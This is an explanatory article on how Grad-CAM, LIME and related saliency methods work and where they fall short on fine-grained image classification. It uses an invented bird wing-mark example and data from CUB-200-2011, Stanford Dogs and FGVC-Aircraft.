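# Grad-CAM, LIME, RISE and XRAI on fine-grained image classification

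## Fine-grained classification and region-based explanations

Fine-grained image classification sorts images into closely related classes, such as bird species, dog breeds or variants of one airliner. Two such classes look alike in most respects, and the discriminative feature, the visible detail that distinguishes them, can be very small. Neural networks have become good at this task, but they output only a label and a confidence, not the detail behind them. A common attempt to explain the output is a saliency map, a grid of numbers the size of the image, usually shown as a heat map. Each number represents how much that location mattered to the classifier's output.

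Grad-CAM, LIME, RISE and XRAI are widely used methods that give region-based explanations, meaning that the values in their maps spread over patches much larger than a pixel. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) point out in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* that a coarse map may be enough for telling cats from dogs. With two bird species, however, it often highlights the whole bird without showing what the model used to tell them apart.

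### From picture to probability

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size, has three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers in total. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers, each with many small learned detectors. Sliding one detector across the grid produces a feature map, which has high values wherever the detector responded strongly. Pooling steps shrink the grids along the way, so the last feature maps are small. The early detectors respond to simple patterns, while the last ones respond to things like object parts. In many networks, the final step averages each of the last feature maps to a single number, then uses a separate set of weights for each class to add these numbers into a class score, or logit.

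Scores can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities, which are all positive and sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all classes, so the probability of a class depends on the scores of all classes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images to show what a network had learned about a class. They maximised the class's score rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. They also tried maximising the probability, but the resulting images were poor.

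### The wing-mark example

The difference between score and probability matters a good deal when two classes are close. In an invented case, the wing-mark example, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels shows a bird of species A. Species B is the rival class, the one a classifier most easily confuses with A. The two birds look alike except for a mark on the wing that only A has. The mark covers 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.5% of the image.

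Suppose the classifier gives A a score of 9, B a score of 8 and the only other class, a duck, a score of 2. Now hide a patch of the breast, whose colour A and B share, and then, separately, hide the wing mark. All these numbers are invented too:

| What the classifier sees | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 9.0 | 8.0 | 73% |
| Shared breast patch hidden | 6.0 | 5.0 | 72% |
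| Wing mark hidden | 7.5 | 8.0 | 38% |

The breast matters twice as much as the mark for the score of A, but it hardly affects the probability, which depends mainly on the mark. Both findings are correct for this classifier because the score and the probability are different outputs. Standard Grad-CAM works from the score, while LIME, RISE and XRAI work from the probability, so a Grad-CAM map can disagree with one of theirs without either being wrong.

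### What a saliency map claims

A saliency map describes a classifier's behaviour and only indirectly the bird in the image. Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score for a given class. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would give this ranking. A deep network is much more complex, but a weighted sum can approximate it near any one image, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. For a colour image, they took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels at each pixel. Computing the map requires one backward pass through the network.

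A bright pixel in a gradient-based saliency map is one where a slight change would move the score a lot. This sensitivity doesn't imply that the pixel is evidence for the class. Methods that hide part of the image estimate what the output would be without that part, and the result can depend on the baseline, meaning the grey, black or blurred content used to replace it. Neither kind of map shows why a region mattered. A bright patch on a wing could mean that the network responds to the wing's colour, its outline or the texture of the feathers.

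Pixel-level maps are also hard to read because they show a scatter of bright dots. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes them as noisy. Region-based methods give up detail to produce more legible maps.

### Four methods and two kinds of region

Region-based methods follow two rather different designs. LIME and XRAI share the first, which divides the image into segments and scores each one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It divides the image into superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture), greys out random selections of them, and fits a linear model to the resulting class probabilities to give each superpixel a weight. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) also start from segments in *XRAI*, but theirs overlap and come in several sizes. XRAI ranks the segments by their attribution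 per unit area, using integrated gradients, a method that assigns every pixel a share of the output.

Both methods score image segments whose borders tend to follow visible edges. In the wing-mark example, the map can pick out the mark exactly if it has its own segment, but if every segment containing the mark also includes half the wing, no choice of weights will separate the two.

Grad-CAM and RISE do not divide the image into segments. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) adds up the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weighting each by its average effect on the class score, then stretches the resulting small grid to the size of the image. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides parts of the image with many random masks, one at a time, and records the class probability for each. Its map is the average of the masks, weighted by those probabilities.

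Grad-CAM and RISE maps are smooth because they come from a coarse grid, and the regions they highlight need not follow outlines in the image. Kapishnikov and colleagues call Grad-CAM's smoothness a side effect of working in a low-resolution layer. Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately make RISE's masks smooth by generating small masks and enlarging them, partly because hiding pixels one by one can make the model's output change erratically. With both methods, a small wing mark tends to blur into the surrounding plumage.

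LIME and RISE need only the classifier's outputs, while Grad-CAM and XRAI need its gradients. In their survey *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) count LIME and Grad-CAM among the most prominent explanation methods for computer vision.

### The datasets

Testers can check whether a map has picked out the right detail only if they know what that detail is. Three fine-grained datasets are often used in this work, and they differ a lot in how much information they provide about it.

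| Dataset | Classes | Images | Split | Marks besides the class label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 bird species | 11,788 | 5,994 training, 5,794 test | Bounding box, 15 parts, 312 attributes |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 breeds | 20,580 | 12,000 training, 8,580 test | Bounding box |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 variants in 70 families from 30 manufacturers | 10,000 | Equal thirds for training, validation and test | Bounding box |

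CUB-200-2011 is the richest of them. For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected images from Flickr and had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, filter and annotate them. Five workers per image clicked on the position of each of 15 body parts, and the dataset records the median position and whether the part is visible. The 312 attributes are yes-or-no properties in 28 groups, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of one part; belly colour, for example, has 15 options. Wah and colleagues describe some pairs of species as "nearly visually indistinguishable, even for expert bird watchers". Their baseline, which predates the use of deep networks on this data, identified the species correctly 17.3% of the time when given the part locations and 10.3% when it had to find them itself.

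Their report doesn't state how the images divide into training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues give the split but misprint the total as 11,988, although their two figures add up to 11,788. More seriously for experiments, Caltech warns on the dataset's web page that the test images may overlap with those of ImageNet, the large general collection on which researchers usually pretrain their networks, so a network may already have been trained on some of the test images.

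Stanford Dogs takes its images directly from ImageNet, so the same worry applies more strongly. In *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues used 100 images per breed for training and the rest for testing. Their introduction gives the total as over 22,000 images, but their table lists 20,580, which matches the split. The feature that distinguishes two breeds varies from pair to pair. It is colour for basset hounds and bloodhounds, which have similar faces, and the face for Japanese spaniels and papillons, which share their colouring. Many of the photographs also contain people. Zhang and colleagues say the dataset marks the positions of 24 parts, but its own paper describes only bounding boxes and breed labels.

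*Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft* (Maji, Rahtu and colleagues, 2013) introduced FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset built from the collections of plane spotters. Some later papers give different counts of its contents; *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection* (2023) reports 10,200 images and 102 variants. Aircraft are rigid, so they don't present the pose problem that birds and dogs do, but the differences between them can be hard to localise in a saliency map. Boeing variants within a family differ mostly in length, and Maji and colleagues suggest that counting windows may be the best way to tell them apart. Because length isn't confined to one region, a map that highlights the entire fuselage might be exactly right for a Boeing 737, though it would be useless for the bird identified by its wing mark. Their baseline classifier,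 which also predates deep networks becoming standard, recognised 94.1% of Eurofighter Typhoons but only 6.1% of 737-300s. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even among the 70 families, one level above variants, some classes differ only in subtle structural details.

Bounding boxes are too loose a test, because a map that falls anywhere on the bird will pass. Part marks allow a stricter one. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) compares the attributes of two CUB species and treats the locations of the parts that differ as the region a good map should highlight. The test uses only the 191 pairs that differ in at most three parts. Two hundred species make 19,900 possible pairs, so by this measure fewer than 1% are close to being as clear-cut as the wing-mark example. The measure is somewhat unreliable, since Wah and colleagues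 concede that part and attribute labels are more open to error and personal judgement than class labels are. Stanford Dogs and FGVC-Aircraft, as published, don't support this kind of test.

### Faithfulness and localisation

Part annotations record where people see the difference between classes, but a classifier may use a different one. For example, a classifier trained on photographs in which seabirds nearly always appear against the sea may learn to recognise them by the water. It would then correctly classify a gull above the waves as a seabird. A map that highlights the waves would be highly faithful, because it shows what the classifier used, but would score poorly on localisation because it misses the annotated bird. A map that highlights the gull would get a perfect localisation score but mislead anyone who relied on it to understand the classification.

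*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, which deliberately links bird type to background by pasting cut-out CUB birds onto new scenes. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while in the test set each kind is split evenly between the two. A classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time in training and half the time in the test. *AIM* (2025) also uses a version in which the match in training is perfect, so using the background fits the training labels as well as using the bird.

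In early work, Simonyan and colleagues expected the most influential pixels to correspond to the object's location, and they entered their saliency maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%, which was respectable for a method that had not been trained on bounding boxes. They first had to extend each map with colour-based segmentation, because the map might cover only the most discriminative part of the object. Such partial coverage is a defect when drawing bounding boxes but desirable on fine-grained data.

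Petsiuk and colleagues later called localisation "merely a proxy", because scoring a map against a box around a car penalises it for showing that the classifier relied on the road. This seems right, but human marks can still be a fair test of a map when there is reason, from evidence other than the marks, to think that the classifier uses the bird and the part that differs.

Localisation also depends on how finely people have annotated the image. If the bird in the wing-mark example fills a third of the frame, a map spread evenly over its body lies entirely on the bird, but only about 1.5% of the map's weight falls on the mark. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) show a similar case with real species in *Finer-CAM*. The Blue Grosbeak differs from the Grandala mainly in the colour of its wings, but the Grad-CAM map for a Blue Grosbeak lies mostly on the blue body that the two birds share. The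 researchers don't treat this as a failure of faithfulness, because the blue body does raise the Grosbeak's score, although it also raises the Grandala's.

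## Grad-CAM: weighting the network's last feature maps

The last feature maps of a convolutional network keep the layout of the image, so a cell in the top left corner of a map responds mainly to the top left of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues built Grad-CAM on these maps because they combine position with fairly abstract content, such as object parts. The fully connected layers that follow the convolutions in some networks lose the position. A late layer can have hundreds or thousands of maps, many of them barely relevant to a given class, so Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight each map.

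### The algorithm

Suppose a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, classifies the photograph in the wing-mark example. The forward pass produces 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells just before the final pooling step, and then the class scores. Let $F^k_{ij}$ be the value of map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$.

A backward pass from the score $S_c$ of the chosen class then gives the derivative of that score with respect to every cell of every map. Each derivative measures how much the score would change if the response in that cell rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over the $Z$ cells of a map (49 here) to get a single weight for the whole map:

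$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}$$

A positive weight means that a stronger response from that detector would, on average over the image, raise the score. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by its weight and adds up the results cell by cell. It then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c F^k_{ij}\right)$$

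The last step is to scale the values to a range from 0 to 1 and enlarge the 7 by 7 grid to 224 by 224 pixels.

The following invented numbers show the sum for three cells and three detectors. For species A, the weights are 0.6 for the breast-colour detector, 0.5 for the wing-mark detector and −0.4 for a webbed-foot detector.

| Cell | Breast-colour response | Wing-mark response | Webbed-foot response | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
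|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Wing | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rippled water | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |

The shared breast again counts twice as much as the mark because the map explains only the score of A. Finer-CAM, covered in a later section, compares classes instead.

Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative values tend to belong to other objects in the image. When they left it out, their top-1 localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. The ReLU is therefore useful when an image contains a cat and a dog. It is less suited to telling two similar birds apart, because it hides useful evidence: a patch of plumage that counts against species A appears as dark as empty sky.

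Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass, which stops at the chosen layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Methods that hide parts of the image need a forward pass for every altered copy. Selvaraju and colleagues describe their own Grad-CAM as typically an order of magnitude more efficient than these methods.

### Why the method reduces to CAM

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM needs a network that ends in average pooling and a single linear layer, as many do. In such a network, the class score is

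$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j F^k_{ij}\right) + b_c$$

where $w_k^c$ is the learned weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. CAM applies the same weights to the maps before the averaging:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c F^k_{ij}$$

The average of $M^c$ over all cells is the class score minus the constant, so a CAM map breaks the score down exactly into contributions from the grid cells.

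Differentiating the class score links CAM to Grad-CAM. The derivative with respect to every cell of map $k$ is $w_k^c / Z$, so the average over cells is also $w_k^c / Z$, which gives $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c / Z$. The Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by $Z$, with negative values set to zero, and the division has no effect once the software scales the map. ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling followed by a linear layer, as CAM requires, so Grad-CAM at its last convolutional layer keeps CAM's exact breakdown of the score, at least for the cells that the ReLU doesn't set to zero.

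CAM's formula doesn't fit networks such as VGG-16, an older design that ends in several fully connected layers. To use CAM on VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers and retrain, which raised the classification error on ImageNet from 30.4% to 33.4%, according to Selvaraju and colleagues. Grad-CAM worked on the original network and localised objects about as well, with a top-1 localisation error of 56.5% against 57.2% for CAM.

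Zhou and colleagues also tried CAM on the CUB birds, using a modified version of GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. They drew a box around the bright part of each map. In 41.0% of images, the box matched the annotated one by the usual criterion (the overlap is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together), compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to these boxes raised the accuracy of species identification from 63.0% to 67.8%, while the annotated boxes gave 70.5%. This is decent evidence that the maps find the bird. It is harder to tell whether they find the detail that separates it from its closest relatives, and the size of the grid limits how precisely they can locate such a detail.

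### How coarse the map is

A ResNet-50 shrinks the image by a factor of 32 in each direction, so each cell of its 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. The 16 by 16 pixel wing mark fills at most a quarter of one cell. The rest of the cell is ordinary plumage, and the map has only one value for the whole cell.

| Network and input | Grid | Image area per cell | Wing mark, if it lines up with the grid |
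|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 224 by 224 | 7 by 7 | 32 by 32 pixels | A quarter of one cell |
| VGG-16, 224 by 224 | 14 by 14 | 16 by 16 pixels | One whole cell |
| ResNet-50, same scene at 448 by 448 | 14 by 14 | 32 by 32 pixels | One whole cell |
| An early layer, 224 by 224 | 56 by 56 | 4 by 4 pixels | 16 cells |

If the mark's position is random, it falls inside a single cell of the 7 by 7 grid only about 28% of the time. Otherwise it straddles two or four cells. On VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid, it almost always straddles several.

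Enlarging the map hides this coarseness but doesn't reduce it. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cell values, so all 50,176 pixels in the enlarged map come from 49 numbers. If only one cell is bright, it becomes a smooth bump, 64 pixels wide and 64 high, that peaks at the cell's centre and falls to zero at the centres of its neighbours. The bump covers 16 times the area of the wing mark. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) warns that interpolation adds artefacts and obscures fine detail.

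*A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) shows the same limit in a ResNet-50 that gave a leaf a 92.9% probability of having downy mildew. The Grad-CAM map covered the discoloured area but spread beyond its visible border, which the study attributes to the low resolution of the last feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues had a similar problem when they used their maps as a starting point for segmentation. In one failed example, the map missed the bicycles, perhaps because the frames were too thin for a 14 by 14 grid.

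Even these cell sizes may overstate the map's precision, because a cell can depend on pixels well outside the square beneath it. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) picked one cell of a 7 by 7 map, altered the image step by step to push the responses in that cell towards zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. For a ResNet-101 and a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a small part such as an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In deep face-recognition networks, cells at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face. These few illustrated cases don't show how large the shift usually is, but they undermine the assumption behind enlarging the map, which is that a bright cell corresponds exactly to the part of the photograph it covers.

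### Earlier layers and larger images

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, and earlier layers have finer grids, which give less coarse maps. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got worse as they moved to earlier layers in VGG-16 and AlexNet, an early deep network. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between neighbouring layers with the same grid size and more where the grid size changed. In the earlier blocks, it no longer highlighted the right animal.

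This happens because early detectors respond to edges and textures, which occur all over a photograph. An edge on the wing may affect the score while an identical edge on a branch does not. Later layers can use the surroundings to distinguish the two, but Grad-CAM gives the whole edge map a single weight, so it highlights both. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* describes maps from 56 by 56 layers as often noisy and less specific to the class. It proposes RefineCAM, which uses the deep layers to guide the finer maps from shallow ones.

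The last layer isn't always the best choice, however. *MalariAI* (2026) used Grad-CAM++, a variant with a different weighting, on small image crops of blood cells. Maps from the usual last layer concentrated on the blood cell no more than chance would predict. Of the four earlier layers tested, only one, with a 4 by 4 grid, did clearly better than chance. The layer one block before it had the same grid size but did not, so both resolution and depth seem to matter. *CASE* (2025) found that the last convolution in DenseNet-201 gave maps that differed clearly between classes, while a different layer gave less consistent results. A poor Grad-CAM result may therefore come from the choice of layer, so comparisons with other methods should report it.

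Changing the network can also give a finer grid. Zhou and colleagues removed several late layers from GoogLeNet, added a new convolutional layer and retrained, which raised the grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The top-1 localisation error fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, but the classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. Unlike moving Grad-CAM to an earlier layer, retraining teaches the new final layers to classify from the finer grid. However, the map then explains a different classifier from the original.

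A larger input gives a finer grid without removing layers. At 448 by 448 pixels, a ResNet-50 ends in a 14 by 14 grid, and the wing mark, now 32 by 32 pixels, can fill a whole cell. This takes roughly four times as much computation. The larger input may also contain detail that was missing before if it comes from a sharper photograph, but enlarging a small photograph adds none. A network trained on small images may respond differently to birds that appear twice as large, so it usually makes sense to train it at the larger size, which again means that the map explains a new classifier.

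### The tiger cat and Guided Grad-CAM

In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues use a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the network predicts "tiger cat", one of several cat classes in ImageNet. Grad-CAM locates the cat easily, but they concede that the low-resolution map leaves it unclear why the network chose this particular kind of cat, which is the kind of question fine-grained classification raises.

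Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail to the map by combining it with guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method. Guided backpropagation carries the gradient of the class score back to the image, but at each ReLU it passes the gradient on only if the gradient is positive and the unit was active in the forward pass. This produces a sharp picture of edges and textures. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it by this picture pixel by pixel, so the fine detail remains only where the map is bright. For the tiger cat, the result shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes.

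Later work gives strong reasons to doubt that the network recognised the tiger cat by its stripes. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that guided backpropagation in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters approximates the input image, whichever class is chosen. Such a network has learned nothing about cats, so a sharp picture can't be evidence of what a network has learned. They also tested a trained VGG-16 on a photograph of a tabby cat, and the guided backpropagation picture barely changed when they switched to the scores of other, randomly chosen classes.

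Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that the guided backpropagation pictures for the cat and the dog were nearly identical, so they multiplied them by the Grad-CAM maps. This makes the region specific to the class, but the detail within it still comes from guided backpropagation, and the stripes may appear simply because they are strong edges. In the wing-mark example, if the Grad-CAM maps for A and B both cover the wing, Guided Grad-CAM would probably show the mark clearly for both species, even the one that lacks it. The randomisation tests in a later section add to these doubts.

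### The HiResCAM objection

Grad-CAM's maps are vague because they are coarse, and they can also highlight the wrong place. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) traced this second problem to the averaging of gradients. Suppose a detector's map has only two cells, one at the wing and one at a branch, and the detector responds with a strength of 2 in both. The derivative of the score is 3 at the wing and 0 at the branch, because the detector's response at the branch doesn't affect the score. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to 1.5 and gives both cells a value of 3, so the branch looks as important as the wing.

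HiResCAM leaves out the averaging and multiplies each response by its own derivative:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}} F^k_{ij}$$

In the example, the wing gets 6 and the branch 0. If a single linear layer follows the last feature maps, each derivative is the learned weight for that cell, and the HiResCAM values add up to the class score minus its constant. Draelos and Carin proved that, for such networks, the map shows exactly which cells raised the score.

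Whether the objection applies depends on how the network ends:

| After the last feature maps | Example | Do the two maps differ? | Which map has the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, then one linear layer | ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet | No | Both |
| One linear layer without pooling | Modified ResNet-34 | Yes | HiResCAM |
| Several fully connected layers | VGG-16 | Usually | Neither |

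With average pooling, the derivative is the same in every cell, as the CAM derivation showed, so averaging the derivatives loses nothing. Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling step to see any difference between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. Zhang and Günther's ImageNet scores fit this pattern. Three of their five networks were ResNets, and the two methods had the same results on five of six measures and differed by 0.0001 on the other.

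Draelos and Carin showed workers 250 pairs of maps that the modified networks produced for everyday objects. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be larger than the HiResCAM one. For birds, they chose Grad-CAM in 57% of answers and HiResCAM in 29%. The paper also reports that HiResCAM has zero error in showing which locations the network used, while Grad-CAM always has some. That comparison is circular because it measures error against the HiResCAM map itself, so the support for the claim comes from the proof.

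So for a standard ResNet on bird photographs, the objection doesn't apply at the last layer, although it returns if one moves to an earlier layer for a finer grid. The guarantee is also only about cells of the feature map, so it doesn't solve the problem Zhang and Günther raise about which pixels a cell depends on. *On Thin Ice* (2025) used HiResCAM and LayerCAM, another method without the averaging step, to explain the detection of small animals in aerial images. That choice may well be sensible, but the proof doesn't cover it, because the networks were object detectors, which have many more layers between the feature maps and the score.

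### Vision transformers

Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which lack the usual convolutional feature maps. They divide the image into square patches and turn each into a token, a list of numbers that the network's layers update. Attention layers mix information between tokens. The common model ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image gives a 14 by 14 grid of patches, and the wing mark could fill exactly one of them.

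To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, one can arrange the tokens back on the grid and treat each dimension of the token vectors as a feature map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes this adaptation. Others are possible because, as *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) points out, a transformer has no single equivalent of a feature map. Researchers may use the patch tokens, the attention matrices, the outputs of the attention layers or values from several other points in the network. Two studies that report "Grad-CAM" for the same transformer may therefore have computed it differently.

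ViT-B/16 usually classifies from an extra class token, which collects information from the patches through attention. After the last attention layer, the patch tokens no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. Grad-CAM therefore has to use tokens from before that layer. Earlier attention layers have already mixed information across the image, so a token at the wing may carry information about the head.

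Other methods use attention directly, such as attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch influences the result. Rollout gives the same map for every class, but gradient-weighted versions also use the class score, much as Grad-CAM does. Kibria and Lafond (2026) used both kinds on CUB-200-2011 in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*. They trained one ViT-B/16 on species labels and another on written descriptions of the birds, then trained both further on the labels. To score the maps, they divided the average brightness around the annotated body parts by the average over the rest of the bird. The model trained first on descriptions produced maps that matched the parts better and spread less into the background, but it was no more accurate at naming species.

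This test is useful on fine-grained data, but a map scores higher for being bright around any annotated part. A map centred on the beak can score well even if the two species have identical beaks and differ only in their wings.

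## LIME: hiding superpixels and fitting a linear model

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so the same procedure works on a ResNet, a vision transformer or a commercial classifier whose weights are secret. Grad-CAM uses a network's internal feature maps, so researchers have to adapt it to each new design. However, LIME's users have to choose how to divide the image into superpixels and what to put in place of the hidden ones. On fine-grained images, these choices can determine whether a small mark shows up in the explanation.

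### The algorithm

LIME first divides the image into superpixels. It then makes many copies of the image, hides a random selection of superpixels in each, and runs the classifier on every copy. Let $f(x_i)$ be the probability of the chosen class for copy $i$, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible in that copy and 0 if it is hidden. LIME looks for the linear model that best predicts the probabilities from the visible superpixels:

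$$\min_{w} \; \sum_i \pi_i \Big( f(x_i) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

The coefficient $w_j$ estimates how much superpixel $j$ adds to the probability when it is visible, and $w_0$ is a constant. The weight $\pi_i$ is larger for copies that resemble the original more closely. The last term, $\Omega(w)$, penalises complicated models. Ribeiro and colleagues made this penalty infinite for any model that uses more than $K$ superpixels. Solving the resulting problem exactly is impractical, so they select $K$ superpixels with Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by least squares. The explanation usually shows only the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

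The widely used Python package differs from the original paper in several ways. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) describe its defaults:

| Step | Original paper | Python package |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Any standard algorithm | Quickshift, which groups pixels by colour and position |
| Choice of superpixels | A random number stay visible | A fair coin flip for each superpixel |
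| Fill for hidden superpixels | Grey | The superpixel's own mean colour |
| Linear model | Lasso, then least squares | Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but keeps them all |
| Display | Top 10 in the image example | Usually the top five |

The package uses 1,000 copies by default. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) also gives 50 superpixels as a default, and the R version of LIME does have that default. Quickshift has no direct setting for the number of superpixels, so the count varies by image. Garreau and Mardaoui observed an average of about 60.

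A thousand copies require a thousand forward passes. Garreau and Mardaoui found that, for smooth models, summing integrated gradients within each superpixel approximates LIME with about 20 gradient computations. On three ImageNet networks, this approximation agreed with LIME on roughly half of the top five superpixels, far more than expected by chance.

### What a coefficient measures

If all copies have equal weight, the coefficient of a superpixel is the difference between two averages:

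$$w_j = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 0]$$

The averages cover copies in which other superpixels are hidden too. With 50 superpixels, each hidden on a fair coin flip, nearly every copy has between 18 and 32 hidden. The chance that a sample of 1,000 copies includes any with ten or fewer hidden is about 1%. The weights $\pi_i$ are larger for copies close to the original, but the sample contains hardly any such copies.

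In fine-grained classification, this can change which part looks most important. In the wing-mark example, the probability of A depends mainly on the mark when the rest of the photograph is visible. Suppose that with half of the other superpixels hidden, the scores are 0 for A, −1 for B and 2.1 for the duck. Hiding the mark still lowers A's score by 1.5, and hiding the breast still lowers the scores of both A and B by 3.

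| What else is hidden | Probability of A, whole photograph | Probability of A, half-hidden photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 10.5% |
| Shared breast patch | 72% | 0.6% |
| Wing mark | 38% | 2.5% |

If all copies were like this one, LIME would give the breast a coefficient of 0.10 and the mark 0.08. The breast's coefficient would be larger because the classifier can hardly distinguish the half-hidden bird from a duck, and the breast helps it do so. The coefficients correctly describe half-hidden photographs, but the user wanted to know about the whole one. The original paper's sampling should reduce this problem because it hides only a few superpixels in some copies.

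### Small marks and sampling error

Fifty superpixels in a 224 by 224 image average about 1,000 pixels each, roughly the area of one cell in ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid. The wing mark would fill a quarter of an average superpixel. Superpixels vary in size, so a white mark on a dark wing may well get its own. A mark that differs only slightly in shade from the surrounding feathers will probably share a superpixel with them.

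LIME can still find a mark that fills only part of a superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple detector that outputs 1 if a particular shape is fully visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, LIME gives that superpixel a coefficient of 1, whatever else it contains, and gives the others 0. LIME could therefore highlight the right superpixel for the wing mark, although about three-quarters of the highlighted area would be ordinary plumage.

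Using about 200 superpixels would shrink the average one to the size of the mark, but their borders may cut through it. Garreau and Mardaoui's detector registers a shape split across $p$ superpixels only when all of them are visible. Each piece then gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is a half for two pieces and an eighth for four. The coefficient halves even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into another superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the importance as evenly divided between the pieces, but with four pieces the coefficients add up to only a half, so some of the importance is lost.

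Smaller coefficients are also harder to distinguish from chance. Of 1,000 copies, about 500 show a given superpixel and 500 hide it. Suppose that the probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 for other reasons. With equal weights, the standard error of the coefficient, or its typical random error, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{500} + \frac{0.2^2}{500}} = \frac{2 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

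A coefficient of 0.08 for the whole mark is about six standard errors above zero. If four superpixels share this effect equally, each gets 0.02, which is barely above the noise. If the classifier needs all four pieces at once, each gets only 0.01. Among 200 superpixels with no real effect, about 11 would reach 0.02 by chance, enough to fill a display of the top five. Detecting an effect of 0.02 as clearly as one of 0.08 would take 16 times as many copies, or 16,000.

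Because of this random error, LIME can highlight different superpixels when only the random seed changes. *GLIME* (2023) shows two runs on the same image that differ noticeably, even though each used 16,384 copies. The linear model explained almost none of the variation in the classifier's output for that image, which suggests that too few copies was not the only problem. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that a linear model may fit poorly if the classifier is highly non-linear, and suggested showing users an estimate of the fit.

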